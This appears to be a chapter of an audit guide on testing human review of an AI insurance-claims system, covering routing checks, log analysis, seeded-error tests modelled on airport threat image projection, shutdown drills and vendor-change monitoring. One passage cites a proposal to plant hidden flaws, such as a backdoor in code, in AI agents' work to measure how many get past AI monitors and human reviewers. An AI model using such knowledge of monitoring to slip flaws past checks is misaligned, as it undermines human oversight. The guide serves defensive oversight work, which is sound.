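*Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 paper on AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. It illustrates this with a small experiment on one task and one AI model, which didn't test the reviewers themselves. At the insurer, adjusters never see the 40,000 claims that the routing rule lets through, so even a perfect adjuster can't correct any of the estimated 75 serious errors in them.

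The auditor should first recalculate the routing for all 50,000 claims from their stored confidence scores, and list those that should have gone to an adjuster but didn't. This takes a computer minutes, and will find claims that skipped the queue during an outage or after an unapproved change to the threshold. The auditor then draws a random sample of the claims that weren't sent to an adjuster, has adjusters decide them without seeing the AI's decision, and looks for why the routing rule missed each error. If several of the missed errors involved handwritten reports, for example, that would be a good reason to route all such claims to a person.

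A sample of 600 unrouted claims should contain about one serious error. If it contains five, the rule is probably no longer working as well as it did in validation, since the chance of finding that many would otherwise be below 1%. Finding none wouldn't prove that the rule works, because the upper bound on the serious error rate would still be 0.5%, or 200 errors a year among the unrouted claims.

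### What the logs can reveal

Most claims systems log when an adjuster opens a file, which documents she views, what she decides and when she finishes. The auditor can therefore easily analyze all 10,000 reviews. The main limitation is that the log doesn't record which decisions were wrong.

The **override rate** alone is weak evidence of whether reviewers catch errors, as the experiment with hiring and banking professionals showed. The table compares three hypothetical teams that reviewed the same 10,000 claims, 175 of which contained a serious AI error.

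| | Decisions changed | Correct changes | Wrong overrides | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 120 (1.2%) | 96 | 24 | 55% |
| Team B | 120 (1.2%) | 20 | 100 | 11% |
| Team C | 1,500 (15%) | 96 | 1,404 | 55% |

Teams A and B have the same override rate, but A catches almost five times as many errors. Team C changes far more decisions than A but catches no more errors. A low rate can mean the adjusters approve everything or the AI has made few mistakes. A high rate can mean the adjusters are careful, they distrust the AI without good reason, or the AI has become worse.

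*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal about AI systems that write and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. The comparison needs enough cases, though. An adjuster reviews about 28 claims a day, and on most days none of them contains a serious error, so even an adjuster who catches every serious error would usually change nothing. The chance of seeing no serious errors in two working weeks, or 280 claims, is below 1%. An adjuster who changes nothing for two weeks should therefore have some of her approvals re-decided.

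**Review time** can show that a proper review didn't take place, since nobody can read a 12-page claims file in 40 seconds. The auditor should look at the shortest reviews as well as the average, because the median could be 11 minutes even if 900 approvals took less than a minute. Long reviews prove less because the recorded time includes the adjuster's breaks. It also helps to check whether the adjuster opened the document that mattered, such as the second surveyor's report.

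**Differences between reviewers** are informative if the system assigns claims at random. Suppose two adjusters each reviewed 5,000 claims, and one made 85 of the 120 changes while the other made 35. That gap is much too large to be chance, but a split of 7 to 3 in a single month could easily be. Neither split shows which adjuster is better, so the auditor should have a sample of each adjuster's claims decided again.

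Faster reviews late in a shift may indicate fatigue. If the median review takes 14 minutes before noon and 6 minutes after 4 p.m., the auditor should compare claims of the same type, because adjusters may save simple files for the afternoon. If the difference persists, a sample of late approvals is a good place to look for missed errors.

Trends in the override rate over several months are harder to interpret. The rate may fall because reviewers defer more to the AI as they become familiar with it, or because the AI has improved. The software vendor Kovrr treats such a fall as a visible sign of automation bias, but only a new sample of the AI's own decisions can distinguish the two explanations.

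### How airports test their screeners

A seeded error is a decision that a tester knows is wrong and places in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it. Each seeded error results in a catch or a miss, so 60 of them give the tester 60 observations. Without seeding, the insurer would have to spend nearly 2,300 hours re-deciding about 3,400 reviewed claims to encounter 60 serious errors.

Airports have long used a similar method. Threat image projection (TIP) is software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without the projected image. The system records every hit and miss.

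*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the studies described here. It covers about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compares the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in the covert tests, and an increase of one standard deviation in the TIP score raised the odds of passing by almost half.

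But screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones. They passed 79% of the covert tests, while average TIP scores rose above 90% in the later years. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to find 90% of real threats. Likewise, the insurer should not assume that its reviewers catch real errors at the same rate as seeded ones.

One likely reason is that some projections look fake, so a screener can learn to spot the flaws without getting better at finding weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. After correcting for how they chose the images, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of projections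 onto loose items in trays but only 8% of those onto bags.

Projected images can also be so easy to spot that scores don't separate good screeners from weak ones. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 cabin-baggage screeners who found nearly all the projected items. Their scores on odd and even days were only weakly correlated (0.33 over seven months), so a high or low score was mostly luck. With a harder set of images, the scores of 74 hold-baggage screeners were much more consistent, with correlations above 0.9 over six months or more.

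American airports had trouble keeping tests of their security screeners secret. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined covert tests in which people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had local staff run the tests, then hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. TSA officials said that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and suspected that some screeners had recognized the local testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners didn't know. The gap between the local and contractor results later narrowed, which officials attributed to better communication with the local managers responsible for the tests.

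The same report found that TSA's TIP records were incomplete. Nearly 14% of airports submitted no results in fiscal year 2013, partly because new X-ray machines had software problems and staff had turned off the projections. According to GAO, TSA has since carried out the recommendation to collect complete data. An auditor who receives a seeded-test report should ask whether it covers every team and every month.

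### Running a seeded-error test

The insurer could run its own test over six months as follows.

1. **Choose the error types from the risk assessment.** The test team prepares 25 misread exclusions, 15 refusals that ignore a document in the file, and 20 underpayments of more than $5,000, roughly in proportion to the errors it expects in routed claims. People who choose test cases by instinct may leave out an important risk. HSToday reports a later GAO finding that one TSA office relied largely on professional judgment to choose its covert tests and so had limited assurance that it was targeting the most likely threats.

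2. **Make the seeds realistic.** The best source is the AI's own past errors, with names, dates and addresses changed. If there are too few, the team can alter one fact in a closed claim. Two adjusters from outside the review team should agree on the right answer. Another can then try to pick out the seeds from a mixed pile of seeds and genuine claims, and the team should replace any she recognizes by something other than the error, such as an outdated letterhead. Each seed should appear on the screen as the AI's decision. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part in an experiment in which people were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it.

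3. **Get written authority.** The head of claims, the compliance and privacy officers and the owner of the payment system should approve the plan, including who may stop the test. Management runs it and internal audit examines it, or audit runs a separate test of its own. Staff representatives should see the rules before the test begins.

4. **Keep the seeds away from customers and the ledger.** The team keeps a confidential list of seed numbers, and the system blocks those claims from letters, payments, reserves, customer histories and official statistics. It first tries one seed in a test copy of the system. Every evening, someone outside the review team checks that each seed is where it should be. An adjuster may also phone the customer or send the case to a fraud investigator, so each seed needs a contact number that the test team answers, and the investigators' manager needs to know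 about the test.

5. **Hide the timing.** Adjusters know that the insurer uses seeds but not when they will appear. The team spreads them at random over the six months, across busy and quiet days and all hours of the shift. If 10 seeds arrive every first Monday, adjusters will soon learn to read carefully on first Mondays.

6. **Record catches by a rule written in advance.** An adjuster catches a seed if she corrects the decision or holds it and refers it to someone who does. If she notices that a payment is too low but replaces it with another seriously wrong amount, she has missed it. The record should include her decision, her reason, the time she took and the documents she opened. Scoring rules can change results considerably. When TSA's own staff replaced a contractor as graders of an annual proficiency test in 2010, the pass rate fell, which officials attributed to stricter scoring.

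7. **Debrief the adjusters and clean up.** The team shows each adjuster the seeds she missed and asks what would have helped her to see the error. It then confirms that no seed remains in the claims records.

Reviewers need to leave correct decisions alone as well as catch errors. An adjuster who reversed every decision would catch every seeded error, but would also overturn every correct decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which people can miss a real signal or react to a false one. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin-baggage study, individual screeners raised alarms on 0% to 19% of ordinary bags. The airport's hold-baggage system also showed harmless test bags, so it could measure false alarms directly.

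The insurer could also seed correct decisions to measure wrong overrides, and this would quickly identify an adjuster who overrides one correct decision in ten. But showing that the rate is probably below the assumed 0.2% would take about 1,500 correct decisions without a single wrong override, so re-deciding the 120 real overrides is the better test.

### What a catch rate of 55% means

Suppose the adjusters catch 33 of the 60 seeds.

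| Type of seed | Seeds | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread exclusion | 25 | 18 | 72% | 52% to 86% |
| Ignored document | 15 | 4 | 27% | 11% to 52% |
| Underpayment | 20 | 11 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| All seeds | 60 | 33 | 55% | 42% to 67% |

A simple formula gives nearly the same interval for the overall rate:

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 60) = 0.55 ± 0.13.

The table uses the Wilson method, a more accurate version for small samples. The insurer can report that its adjusters caught 55% of the seeds and that a rate anywhere from 42% to 67% would fit the result reasonably well. More seeds would narrow the range:

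| Seeds | Caught | 95% interval | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 34% to 74% | 40 |
| 60 | 33 | 42% to 67% | 24 |
| 100 | 55 | 45% to 64% | 19 |
| 200 | 110 | 48% to 62% | 14 |
| 400 | 220 | 50% to 60% | 10 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many seeds. If each seed takes two hours to prepare and 15 minutes to review, 60 seeds take 135 hours and 240 seeds take 540. The insurer should decide how much precision it needs before the test starts. Otherwise, a manager who dislikes an early result may ask for more seeds until the figure improves.

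The results for each type of error may be more useful than the average. The gap between the rates for misread exclusions and ignored documents is too large to be easily explained by chance, although neither rate is known precisely. Adjusters can now open the full file, but the audit team may find in the log that they rarely do so when the AI's summary looks complete. A required list of documents could fix that more cheaply than general training in AI risks.

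The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of seeded errors. If ignored documents made up half of the real errors and the other two types a quarter each, the same catch rates would give a weighted average of about 45%. The insurer should recalculate the average whenever it gets better information about the errors its system makes.

The seeded errors appear one at a time, so the 55% applies to isolated errors. To test a common-cause failure, the team could place six refusals with the same mistaken reason in the queue on one day. An adjuster might correct all six without telling anyone, and the system would then keep making the same mistake in claims that no adjuster sees. The team should record whether the adjuster reports the pattern. It should also count the six as one event, since an adjuster who recognizes the first will probably recognize the rest.

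### How seeds can change the result

People are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so adding seeds could raise the measured catch rate above the rate in a year without seeds. About 1.75% of the insurer's routed claims contain a serious error. Adding 60 seeds over six months raises that share to about 2.9%, and adding them all in one month would raise it to more than 8%.

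Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, measured this effect in students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, the researchers added extra screens that always contained a target. Detection on the ordinary screens rose from 68.7% without the extra screens to 74.4% with them. For the letter that appeared in most of the extra screens, detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, it rose by 3 points, which could have been chance.

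Finding a letter is much simpler than judging a claim, so the insurer can't use these figures to work out how far to adjust its 55%. But they suggest that seeding water-damage errors could make adjusters more alert to water damage without helping them notice an underpaid roof. Varying the seeded errors reduces that problem, and spreading them over a long period keeps the share of errors closer to normal.

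The insurer could also keep a few seeds in the queue all year, as airports do. The extra alertness would then be part of the control, and the measured catch rate would reflect the adjusters' normal working conditions. If the insurer later stopped seeding to save money, it could no longer rely on the old rate.

The insurer faces a similar choice about whether to give immediate feedback. In the letter experiment, people who received feedback on the extra screens did better than those who didn't, and Becker and colleagues recommend it, especially after a miss. But an adjuster who learns that she has just missed a seed will probably read more carefully for the next few hours and tell her colleague, which could distort the measured catch rate. The insurer should debrief adjusters at the end of the test if it mainly wants to measure the catch rate, or tell them the same day if it mainly wants to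 keep them alert.

### Fairness to the adjusters

A secret test of named employees can easily damage trust, particularly if they first hear of it in a disciplinary meeting. The insurer should tell them beforehand that it uses seeds, what it records, who sees individual results and what those results can lead to. Airport screeners, for example, know that TIP monitors them. The insurer should be equally open about the log analysis, which in effect tracks how people spend their working day.

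Sixty seeds are enough for a rough estimate of the review's overall catch rate, but too few to rank two adjusters. If one adjuster catches 19 of 30 seeds (63%) and the other catches 14 of 30 (47%), a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five if they were equally good.

Buser and colleagues found that an airport needed about 100 projections per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was luck. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 projections per screener. These numbers are only a rough guide, because claims adjusters may differ more or less than screeners do. But 30 seeds are clearly too few to decide someone's bonus.

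Some airports nevertheless reward or penalize screeners according to their TIP scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a threshold. The insurer would do better to use its first results to fix the procedure. If both adjusters miss most of the ignored documents, the screen or the workload is a more likely cause than carelessness. A single missed seed can still justify a conversation with the adjuster, and a log showing hundreds of approvals in a few seconds each can justify stronger action.

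The insurer also needs a way to deal with an adjuster whose decisions prove unreliable. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the ICO expects organizations to have a process for re-reviewing or overturning such decisions. For the insurer, this means being able to list every claim that adjuster approved and contact the affected customers.

### Proposals to test AI oversight this way

Several recent publications recommend deliberately planting errors as part of overseeing AI. The ICO suggests that organizations consider "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes tracking the share of planted errors that reviewers catch over time, and also testing reviewers without the machine's help. The consulting firm RGP recommends adding failures to the queue to keep reviewers' skills from fading.

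*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) proposes that companies building the most advanced AI systems plant flaws throughout the work of AI agents, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers. The companies would then measure what share of the flaws gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

The insurer could copy this by placing its seeds before the routing rule instead of directly in the adjusters' queue. If the rule sends 70% of serious errors to adjusters and they catch 55% of those, the rule and the adjusters together catch 0.70 × 0.55, or about 39%, of serious errors. A report that gave only the 55% would make the control look better than it is. But with 60 seeds, only about 42 would reach an adjuster, so the estimate of the adjusters' catch rate would be less precise.

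These publications propose tests but don't report results from a working review queue. The closest evidence for AI oversight comes from experiments such as the one with physicians in Pakistan. An organization that runs a seeded test therefore has no reliable industry average to compare its result with.

### Testing whether the insurer can stop the system

The design test may already have included a drill in which an adjuster tried to have refusals under one clause stopped. A full drill also times each step and checks that people can do the work while all or part of the AI system is suspended. The insurer could start by suspending refusals for gradual water damage, since delaying a refusal for a few hours harms customers less than delaying a payment.

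The drill can start with the six identical seeded refusals. The times might look like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The sixth refusal with the same wrong reason reaches an adjuster |
| 9:50 | She reports a pattern to her team leader |
| 11:20 | The head of claims, who alone can order a stop, comes out of a meeting and orders it |
| 11:45 | IT suspends refusals under the clause |
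| 12:30 | The test team finds that the morning's refusal letters are still going to the printer, and stops them |

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a similar measurement, which divides the total time into three parts: from an AI agent's action to a monitor's warning, from the warning to a human review, and from the review to a fix. Here these took 50, 90 and 70 minutes. The longest delay was the wait for the head of claims, and the insurer can shorten it at no cost by authorizing a deputy to order a stop.

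The drill should also check that the system has stopped. After IT reports success, the test team submits a water-damage claim and checks whether the system still issues a refusal. The team then looks for other routes by which refusals could still go out, such as an overnight batch, a queue of letters or a vendor's server that retries unfinished claims. The next morning, someone checks that the system hasn't restarted by itself.

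An announced drill on a quiet Tuesday measures the team's response time under the best conditions. Once the procedure works, the insurer should repeat the drill without warning the team, preferably in the evening or at a weekend, when the usual managers are away. It needs an agreed way to cancel the drill if a real emergency occurs.

The manual process also needs testing. The insurer receives 960 claims a week, and each takes 40 minutes to decide without AI, for a total of 640 hours. An adjuster has about 31 hours a week for claims, so replacing the system completely would take about 21 adjusters. The insurer has two reviewers, and their queue is already full.

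Suspending only the affected refusals is more realistic. If there are 250 a week, adjusters need about 167 hours to decide them, which would take five or six people. During the drill, the insurer should find out which teams can release people for this work and whether those people still have the access rights, templates and price lists they need.

It should then time the adjusters as they decide 20 claims without the AI. If adjusters who have spent a year checking the AI now need 55 minutes instead of 40, a complete shutdown would require about 28 people, not 21. The plan should specify which claims to handle first when there aren't enough people, such as those from families who can't live at home.

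Finally, the insurer has to decide who may restart the system and on what evidence. The vendor's assurance that the problem is fixed isn't enough. The insurer could run 60 new water-damage claims through the corrected system and, before any letter goes out, have adjusters decide the same claims without seeing the system's decisions. If comparing the two sets of decisions reveals no serious errors, the system's error rate on such claims is probably below 5%. The insurer can then resume refusals under the clause, with adjusters still checking every one for the first few weeks.

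## Judging the result, reporting it and deciding when to test again

In the insurer's test, adjusters caught 55% of the known errors placed in their queue, and every review that the auditor sampled had a signature. Whether 55% is enough depends on how many serious errors remain. On the insurer's figures, which are still illustrative, the system makes 250 a year. The routing rule lets 75 of them through unseen, adjusters see the other 175, and they create about 20 of their own by overriding correct decisions:

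75 + 175 × (1 − 0.55) + 20 ≈ 174 serious errors a year.

To meet the board's limit of 150, adjusters would have to catch just over 68% of the errors they see, or 69% rounded up.

| | Catch rate | Serious errors left a year |
|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 250 |
| Assumed when the insurer chose routing | 80% | 130 |
| Measured | 55% | 174 |
| Bottom of the measured interval | 42% | 197 |
| Top of the measured interval | 67% | 153 |

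The control fails its tolerance because it would leave too many errors even at the top of the interval. The risk register should now show 174 serious errors a year and an expected loss of about $1.4 million. The separate entry for a common-cause failure stays the same because the test used isolated errors.

The estimate of 250 serious errors a year is less certain than the catch rate. If the system made 70, about 63 would remain after review, and if it made 640, more than 400 would. At a catch rate of 55%, the insurer meets its limit only if the system makes about 210 or fewer. The auditor can't rule out a number that low, but an uncertain result counts as above tolerance. The real catch rate may also be lower than 55%, since airport screeners found a smaller share of real weapons than of projected ones.

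A control that fails to meet its tolerance can still be worth having. This one costs $150,000 a year and removes about 76 serious errors, which would have cost about $600,000.

### Grading the weakness by the harm it allows

Suppose the auditor also tests the review of motor claims and finds that 30 of 40 files lack a date. The adjusters there still catch 85% of serious errors and keep the total well within its limit. Counting missed steps would make the motor review look worse than the household one, even though the household review leaves too many families without money they are owed. The missing dates in the motor files still need fixing.

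*AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), offers a better way to grade the two. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of American public companies, and the standard covers controls over financial reporting, so it applies to claims decisions only by analogy. Under the standard, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error and on how large the error could be. It does not depend on whether an error has occurred, so the head of claims can't have the finding downgraded on the grounds that no customer has complained.

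The standard also tells auditors to look at weaknesses in combination. If the routing rule lets through many claims with handwritten reports and adjusters rarely open attachments, each weakness might look moderate alone, but together they leave almost no protection for a family whose evidence is in a handwritten attachment.

The IIA's *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, a 2025 guide, suggests a "high" rating for a finding that exposes the organization to unacceptable risk. The insurer's board has already set a limit on acceptable risk, so a residual risk above that limit rates high. The guide recommends that the board agree to the rating criteria. It also warns against calling an activity "satisfactory" overall when the audit has found a significant problem, even if many smaller things went well.

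### When another control may compensate

Management may reply that another control makes up for the weak review. The PCAOB accepts this argument only if the other control is precise enough to prevent or detect an error large enough to matter. In the insurer's case, the auditor should also ask whether someone has tested the control and whether it catches errors before they harm the customer.

The insurer's weekly sample of 12 claims is not precise enough, because it will almost never include a particular wrong refusal. The complaints process comes too late.

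Timing matters more here than in accounting. In an example from the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer, inventory tags fail to protect a company's stock, but a physical count keeps the accounts correct even if the stock is gone. A control that finds a wrong refusal five weeks later also corrects the insurer's records, but it comes too late to help the family.

The proposed rule that blocks a refusal when the AI's summary omits a document could qualify once someone has tested it, because it would take effect before the letter goes out.

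### Finding the cause

A serious error reaches a customer because the AI made it and the review didn't stop it. The causes COSO lists for AI errors are configuration errors, faulty document retrieval, prompt design, poor data, and model or vendor changes that bypassed change control. To find out why the review missed an error, the auditor can compare the seeded errors that adjusters caught with those they didn't.

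| Cause | What the auditor would see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Errors turn up in claims that no adjuster saw | Add a rule for that type of claim, or reset the threshold and validate it again |
| Information | Adjusters catch the error when they open the right document and miss it when they don't | Show the document on the screen, or block approval until the adjuster opens it |
| Time | Misses cluster in short reviews and on busy days | Add adjusters, or send them fewer claims |
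| Skill | Adjusters read the right document with enough time and still accept the error | Clarify the claims manual, train adjusters on that error, or use specialists |
| Incentives | Adjusters recognize the error in an interview but say they would not have overridden it | Change the targets, and make overriding as easy as agreeing |

If the seeds match the real mix of errors, the adjusters miss about 79 errors a year. Roughly 32 involve an ignored document, 26 an underpayment and 20 a misread exclusion. Suppose the log shows that adjusters opened the ignored document in 5 of the 15 seeds of that type and caught the error in 4 of those 5. In the other 10, they didn't open the document and missed every error. This suggests that adjusters miss these errors mainly because they haven't seen the document, rather than because they lack the skill to spot the error.

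The document rule should therefore help more than training. If the rule stopped three quarters of the errors caused by ignored documents, it would prevent about 24 that adjusters now miss and about 14 in claims they never see. The total would fall from 174 to about 136. Training that raised the adjusters' catch rate for these errors to 72%, their rate for misread exclusions, would leave about 154, because it would not affect the claims they never see.

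The insurer can also narrow what the AI may decide. Suppose 1,500 claims a year have reports from more than one expert, and these account for nearly all the ignored documents. If adjusters decided those claims instead, the AI could no longer ignore documents in them. If the adjusters made a serious error in 1% of the claims, they would add 15 errors, bringing the total to about 138. Narrowing is often the quickest remedy because the insurer can do it without waiting for software changes.

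### Writing the finding

A reader should be able to learn from the finding what the organization requires, what the auditor tested and found, why it happened, what harm follows, and who will do what by when. The IIA quotes its Standards as requiring auditors to work with management to identify root causes when possible, and to consider both likelihood and impact. A bare rating such as "needs improvement" gives management nothing to act on. A finding for the insurer might read:

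> **Human review leaves more serious claims errors than the board allows. We rate this finding high.** The board's limit is 150 serious errors a year in household claims. Internal audit estimates that 174 remain after review, so about 24 more customers a year than the board accepts lose money, an average of $8,000 each. In a six-month test, adjusters caught 33 of 60 known errors (55%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 67%). If the AI system makes 250 serious errors a year, between 153 and 197 would remain after review. The figure of 250 comes from a sample and could be much lower or higher. All 40 reviews in a separate sample had signatures. Adjusters missed 11 of 15 errors in which the system had ignored a document. In 10 of those 11 cases, they had not opened the document, and the screen let them approve the refusal anyway. From Monday, adjusters will decide all claims with more than one expert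 report. Within 60 days, the head of claims will introduce a rule that blocks refusals when the summary omits a document. Internal audit will test the rule before closing this finding.

The finding mentions the signatures because management will bring them up, and it places them where readers can't mistake them for evidence that the review works. If the head of claims disputes the rating, the report can include both views, but it should not understate the number.

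The auditor shouldn't close the finding on the day the new rule goes live. The PCAOB expects a replacement control to have run long enough for the auditor to test it. The auditor could start by submitting 50 old files, each with a document missing from its summary. If the rule blocks all 50, it probably fails in fewer than 6% of such cases.

### What the board needs

The board must decide whether to let the AI keep refusing household claims under the present arrangement. To decide, it needs the measured residual risk with its uncertainty, the limit it set, and the options management can offer. The number of completed reviews and the percentage of staff with AI training can go in an appendix.

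| Choice | Serious errors left a year | Extra cost | When it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present review | 174 | None | Already running, but above the limit |
| Block refusals that omit a document | 136 | $20,000 once | In about two months |
| Have adjusters decide claims with several expert reports | 138 | $60,000 a year | Next week |

The insurer could sensibly start with the third choice and switch to the second once the rule has passed its test. Both estimates leave little margin, so management shouldn't present either choice as having solved the problem.

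If management prefers to keep the present review and accept 174, it can argue for a higher limit, but the board has to agree, and the minutes should record that the request came after the test. Under the Standards that The IIA quotes, a chief audit executive who concludes that management has accepted a risk above tolerance must discuss it with senior management and, if that doesn't resolve the matter, take it to the board. She isn't responsible for resolving the risk.

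### Several tolerances instead of one pass mark

COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to change because generative AI gives variable results. It expects organizations to rely increasingly on tolerances for several measures instead of a single pass or fail. Its examples include accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability, security and how fast the model changes.

Separate limits could be useful to the insurer because its overall catch rate was 55%, but its rate for ignored documents was only 27%. It could set one limit for total serious errors, another for the catch rate on each main error type, a third for wrong overrides and a fourth for the time it takes to stop the system.

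More measures also make it easier to excuse a bad result. Management could point to three good figures and call the fourth an outlier, or average all four. The board should therefore decide in advance which limits the system must meet regardless of the others. For the insurer, the limit of 150 serious errors should be one of these. Adding measures produces more false alarms too. With ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of tests would produce at least one. A breach of a minor limit should therefore lead to a review before anyone stops the system. COSO presents the idea as a likely development and proposes no numbers.

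### When to test again

The estimate of 174 depends on how many errors the AI makes, how many of them reach an adjuster, and what the adjusters do with them. A new test is needed after any event that could change one of these, and it can be limited to the part that may have changed.

| Event | What may have changed | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or changed prompt | The AI's error rate and the confidence scores used for routing | A new random sample and the threshold |
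| New type of case, such as policies for rental homes | Everything | A sample and seeded errors from the new cases, before the AI decides any alone |
| Three or fewer overrides in a month, or 18 or more | The AI's error rate or the adjusters' attention | All of that month's overrides and a sample of approvals |
| Three complaints about one clause in a week | The error rate under that clause | Recent refusals under the clause, the same day |
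| Staff cuts that leave less than 15 minutes for each review | The catch rate | A new set of seeded errors |

The override limits assume that about 10 overrides a month is normal. At that level, chance alone would push the monthly count outside the limits about once every three or four years, so the insurer can investigate every time. Insurance Thought Leadership would add unexpected differences between customer groups and a move into a new jurisdiction as triggers. It also argues that an organization that reduces its reviews should be able to show evidence for the change.

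Triggers don't catch slow changes, such as adjusters gradually ceasing to open attachments, so the insurer also needs scheduled tests, perhaps a small sample every week and a seeded test every year. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year to make them unpredictable.

The standard also lets an auditor rely on a fully automated control without repeating an earlier test if she verifies that the control hasn't changed and finds that the general controls over program changes, access and operations still work. This could apply to the insurer's document rule but not to the adjusters, because their attention can change even when the software doesn't.

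No authority has settled how often to test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected open questions for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants asked how often to monitor, whether dates or events should determine the timing, and whether "continuous" monitoring has to be continuous. The publication doesn't answer these questions, and its literature search ended in June 2025. An auditor can cite it to show that no accepted interval exists, but not to defend a particular one.

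Rao and colleagues also report doubts about whether human monitoring can keep up as systems grow and vendors release new versions quickly. Correct answers to compare with the AI's output often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist.

The insurer should recalculate its residual risk before it expands the system's use, even if nobody has changed the model. If claims grew from 50,000 to 250,000 a year, the same error rate would produce 1,250 serious errors a year instead of 250, and two adjusters could review only a fifth as large a share of the claims. The insurer needn't sample a fixed percentage of claims, because a random sample of 600 estimates the error rate about as precisely among 250,000 claims as among 50,000.

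### When a vendor can change the system unseen

The first trigger in the table works only if the insurer knows that the model has changed. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that they couldn't see what outside applications do with their data. COSO says an organization may need to require vendors to notify it of changes, or may need independent verification.

The vendor may offer an outside auditor's report on its controls, and the PCAOB gives useful questions for reading one. A report that describes controls without testing them is not evidence that they worked. The internal auditor should check which period the report covers, because a report on January to September does not cover an update made in November. They should also check which services it covers, what the tests found, and whether the controls work only if the customer does something as well.

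The standard also accepts evidence from the customer repeating selected work itself, which requires less help from the vendor. The insurer could keep 200 old claims with known answers and run them through the system every week, without sending letters or making payments. Because a generative system's answers can vary between runs even when nothing has changed, the insurer first has to measure that variation. If two runs on the same day usually differ on 2 of the 200 decisions and this week's run differs on 15, something has probably changed, and the insurer should ask the vendor and draw a new sample of live claims. A stable result is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since an update might affect only cases unlike those 200.

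A contract can make the rest easier. The insurer could ask for:

- notice before any change to the model, its safety filters or its document search, with time to test the new version;
- a version number with every decision;
- the right to stay on the old version, or return to it, if the new one fails the test;
- prompt notice of faults that other customers have found;
- access to logs, and either a right to audit or a regular independent report that includes tests.

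A small insurer may not get a large vendor to agree to all of this. Notice of changes and version numbers are probably the terms most worth negotiating for, because the insurer can use them to see when its own tests are out of date. If the vendor refuses even those, the insurer should schedule tests more often and let the system make fewer decisions on its own. The audit report should also disclose this limitation and give the start and end dates of the auditor's tests.
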